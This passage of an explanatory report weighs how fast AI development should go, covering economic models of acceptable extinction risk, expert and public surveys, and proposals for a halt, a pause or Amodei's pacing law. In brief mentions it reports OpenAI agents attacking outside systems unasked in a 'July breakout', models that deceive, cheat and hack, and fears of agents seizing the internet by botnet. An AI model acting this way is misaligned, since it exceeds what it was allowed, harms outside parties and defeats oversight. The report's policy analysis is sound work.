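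At first the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so the growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the right side rises until it reaches 10 and they stop using the AI. If the value of extra consumption falls slowly (log utility), people use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, but take a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, they stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% total risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, they never start in either case.

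Jones invented the 1% and 2% risks for illustration. A second model calculates the largest one-time risk people should accept in return for permanently faster growth, so it doesn't need those figures. The first column of the table gives γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Unlimited consumption at once |
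|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. The benefit of living longer has no such limit in the model. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so people can accept more extinction risk directly in exchange for lower mortality. Like Bostrom, Jones finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra income would improve their lives more.

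Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no longer lives, valuing the future more lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because many more people then get longer lives. But the model compares using AI now with never using it. If people could build a safer version 20 years later, most of those future people would get the longer lives anyway.

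Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025, after correcting an error in the code, Houlden reported that a pause was the best choice for some parameter values. Jones also concedes the point behind the objection to Bostrom's footnote, which is that in these models a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that people who consider extinction worse should accept less risk.

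### What is a lower risk worth?

A society can make AI safer by spending money as well as by waiting. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an average American's life when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

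If a year's delay lowered AI risk by one percentage point, it would be worth more to an average American than a year's income, so lost growth alone is a weak reason to hurry. Lost lives are a stronger reason. If safe AI would have prevented every death during that year, eliminating a 0.75% chance of dying would be worth $75,000 on the same scale.

Jones then estimates how much the US should spend on making AI safer. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

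None of this counts future generations. If people also valued one future generation as large as today's population, the best share would be 29.5%. If a life were worth $5 million, the best share would be 8.3%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Like the value of delay, the best share depends heavily on safety productivity.

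### Dangers that grow during the wait

The world could become more dangerous during a slowdown, which is Carlsmith's main doubt about long delays. AI may help more people make biological weapons, and defences may not improve fast enough. A pause on new frontier models would not remove existing ones, some of which did badly in FAR.AI's test of safeguards.

In the example at the start of this section, the best wait for the sake of humanity's whole future was 29 years. If existing AI raised the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best wait would fall to seven years. But this risk counts against waiting only to the extent that safe superintelligence would remove it. If it removed only half, the best wait would be 14 years. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after safe superintelligence were still dangerous.

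This is also a reason to pause earlier, before there is AI that makes such weapons easier to build. Bostrom sees it as a reason to keep a late pause short, and he also worries about swarms of autonomous drones and a major war over AI. In his model, doubling the ordinary death rate during the pause shortens the best delay only modestly, but a greater danger would shorten it more.

A badly designed pause could create its own dangers. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to armies, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. A recession caused by the pause might make people see politics as a fight over limited resources, and so increase conflict.

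A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge will usually not be very old or ill, so they may always prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may feel the same. Competition between developers makes this unlikely today. The danger would be greater if a single international body decided when the pause ended.

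### Could limited AI supply the benefits?

A slowdown delays only the benefits that need the systems it restricts. IFP proposes limiting frontier research but letting companies keep developing applications. AI could then still help design drugs or improve weather forecasts. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre that goes further and gives up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Developers would instead build "tool AI", which might provide many of the same benefits with less risk that humans lose control.

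If such tools could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would, present people would lose 0.375% instead of 0.75% for each year of waiting. In the same example, the best wait for them would increase from 10 years to 16.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then must reach billions of people. But people could wait longer as soon as they were confident that such treatments were coming. In his example, if age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because fewer people would die during the whole wait than now die in ten years.

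Carlsmith expects tool AI to involve larger sacrifices than its supporters hope. Some research may need systems that can plan and run long projects on their own, which the proposal rules out. Limited tools can also be dangerous if people misuse them. A narrow system that designs proteins for vaccines can't seize power, but it might help someone design a toxin.

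## What do researchers, forecasters and companies say about the right speed?

How long it is worth delaying AI development depends on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer. Nobody has measured either, so people making the decision today look to expert opinion. Experts disagree widely, and some of their answers depend on how the question is worded.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

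In late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that 2,778 people replied, about 15% of those reached. One question asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

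| Preferred speed | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 35% of the researchers surveyed preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster, so they had no common view. The question assumed that everyone would speed up or slow down together, so the answers don't show whether these researchers wanted one company or country to slow down alone.

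These answers are also hard to apply today. "Current speed" meant the speed of 2023, so if progress is now twice as fast, a researcher who chose that answer would now be asking for a slowdown. "Slower" can also mean several things, as the first section explained.

Wording also affected the answers about risk. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when the question covered only cases where this happens because humans can't control AI, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one.

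*AI Researchers' Views*, the study mentioned earlier, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured more openness from companies, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines. The sample is small and the interviewers chose it, but it shows that researchers can share a worry about fast progress without agreeing on a limit.

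### What forecasters and the public add

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%. The median AI expert put it at 3%.

Their record on AI is worse. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, and that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. Someone who expects AI to stay weak will also expect it to do little harm, so these errors make the 0.4% less reassuring. They don't show that the true risk is high, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the same way.

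A single estimate of risk also can't show whether a slowdown would help. Forecasters would have to give separate estimates for fast and slow progress. The AI Futures Project gave such a pair of figures, 75% and 40%, but only as an example.

Americans seem to favour caution. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe, or never developed.

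These questions presented speed as the alternative to safety. A question that mentioned delayed cures or a Chinese lead might get different answers. The 2026 midterm elections don't clearly show what voters think about speed either. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the policy professor Shobita Parthasarathy thinks voters showed that they are "unhappy about AI". But a voter who fears losing a job may not care how quickly companies develop frontier models.

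### Halt, or delay until 2040

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants a global halt. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research rejects three alternatives: a US government project to reach superintelligence first, because the country would be racing to build something it couldn't control; light regulation, because it does nothing about loss of control; and mutual sabotage between countries, because it could start a war.

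MIRI recommends that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring they would need to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Building it could take years, and countries could begin before they agree that a halt is necessary. During a halt, developers could still build narrow AI for uses such as medicine, but governments would restrict the publication of methods that make superintelligence cheaper to build.

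The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the long US-Chinese pause described earlier, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios for *First look* that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, and make AI companies open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

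MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about that openness. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that letting researchers share ideas freely might produce an algorithm so efficient that no limit on data centres could contain it. A co-author of the plan replied that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, either could run it in secret. The two groups are closer than they appear on how long the delay should be. The AI Futures Project includes a much longer halt, called Plan S, as an option and says it might be better than Plan A.

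The group has also become more willing to stop early. In August, its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing would already be clearly good. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group thought the US should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

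### Prepare now, decide later

The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP finds three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to pace development is a good response.

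The letter gives no specific evidence for these claims, so IFP looked for some. It found empirical support for the first, though with much uncertainty. The other two depend more on qualitative arguments, which it could not rule out. The signatures are some evidence, because the signers work where the most capable models are built. But the signers chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

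IFP proposes 23 measures that it thinks are worth taking even if the danger turns out to be small. For example, Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, at least $84 million a year, and a public-private group would build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. IFP also worries that governments without a plan may panic when something goes wrong and respond with a blunt measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also take computing power away from safety research.

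Preparation appeals to people who disagree about the danger, but it postpones the hardest choice, which is deciding which research is too dangerous and when to restrict it. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to make that choice if progress stays exponential.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The July breakout at OpenAI had also alarmed him. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

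Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, which is why he now wants the extra year or two mentioned earlier. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier company, common limits among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

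Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He then outlines a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
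- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer.
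- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

To stop China from catching up, Stanton reports, Amodei would combine these rules with export controls on chips, better security and action against distillation.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

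### How much time would the wait buy?

A company could continue its research during the wait with its previous model, which is only slightly weaker. But the wait would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. The table shows Lifland's median projections, which are highly uncertain.

| Length of wait, if it applies throughout the takeoff | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
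|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for the arrival of superintelligence. They used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. If the result is right, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest of the delay would have to come from a longer wait or from the fifth part of his law.

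Anthropic's six-week training delay has even less effect in Lifland's projection, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its commercial lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

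The mathematician Olle Häggström wants developers to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait he revised the figure to 85 km/h. The comparison is fair if driving more slowly doesn't help the driver find the edge. Amodei expects slowing down to help, because researchers would use the time to study their models.

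Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

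### Press ahead

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for speed in two essays from 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* argues that AI is a tool that people own and control, that it has no wish to harm anyone, and that the greatest risk is Chinese dominance. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* adds that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

The loss of life is real, as the previous section explained, but the argument about control is weaker. An AI system can cause harm without having wishes like a person's. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July although nobody had asked them to.

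The White House adviser David Sacks has asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down if they want to. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, presents this question as exposing a bluff. A company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so a little. But Amodei, quoted by Stanton, answers that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Companies that agree on a common speed also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors.

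### Who gains from the rules?

In September Sacks accused the companies of trying to form a cartel, and in November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry uses regulation to serve itself. His main argument is that the fixed costs of regulation are a heavier burden for small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million.

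The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent, saying that the airlines had captured it and that it approved no new major airline in 40 years. The columnist, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the piece, so its claims need checking against other sources. The piece also criticizes Amodei's first essay for leaving out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits because it grows with the harm a product does. Amodei addresses this in his second essay, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, by saying that complying with the new law should not protect companies from liability.

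The strength of the fixed-cost argument depends on who has to follow the rules. A company that can train a frontier model already spends billions of dollars, so a fixed cost of $50 million would not keep it out. Sacks worries about the many small, customised models that businesses use, which a law limited to frontier models would not cover. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Extending the law to small models would make AI safer in one respect, but it would also strengthen Sacks's objection.

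Speed limits could help or hurt the leading company. A required wait before using a new model hurts the leader most, because it has the best model to hold back. But a cap on how fast all companies may advance could stop a newcomer from overtaking the leader.

Dave Karpf distrusts the companies as much as Sacks does but draws the opposite conclusion, that the government should set the rules and hold companies liable for harm. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf says he believes Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

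Karpf's most specific objection is that pay will compromise the evaluators inside companies. They aren't independent if Anthropic's investors pay them what its engineers earn, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Banks also have outside supervisors in their offices, but those supervisors have legal authority. Karpf wrote this in September, when Anthropic was inviting evaluators in voluntarily. Amodei later proposed making them compulsory, which would give them more power but leave open who pays them.

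None of this shows whether pacing would work. A common speed limit can serve both the industry and the public, as it does in Gan's model of competing companies. The companies' motives are a better reason to keep them from writing the details of a limit than to reject pacing.

### Facts, values and feasibility

The largest disagreement is factual and concerns how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, which is longer than the American lead and so requires a deal with China. MIRI thinks the science is too immature to give a date. If they agreed on how much time is needed, much of their disagreement about policy would disappear.

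People's values affect the decision most when waiting would lower the risk only slightly. If another year of research would lower it by half a percentage point, then under Carlsmith's rule someone who counts only people alive today should stop waiting, while someone who counts all future generations should continue. If the year would lower the risk by five points, both should wait.

People also disagree about whether AI development can be slowed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people give up on restraint too easily, since societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries have also largely avoided human cloning without a formal agreement. These cases show that slowing a technology isn't unusual, but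 the vaccine case differs from AI, where countries may fear that a rival will use the technology to dominate them.

In the US, the immediate obstacle is political. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they pass. Advocates differ on whether to adjust their proposals to such limits. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks it is infeasible, while Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Their proposals therefore differ more than their views about which speed would be safest.
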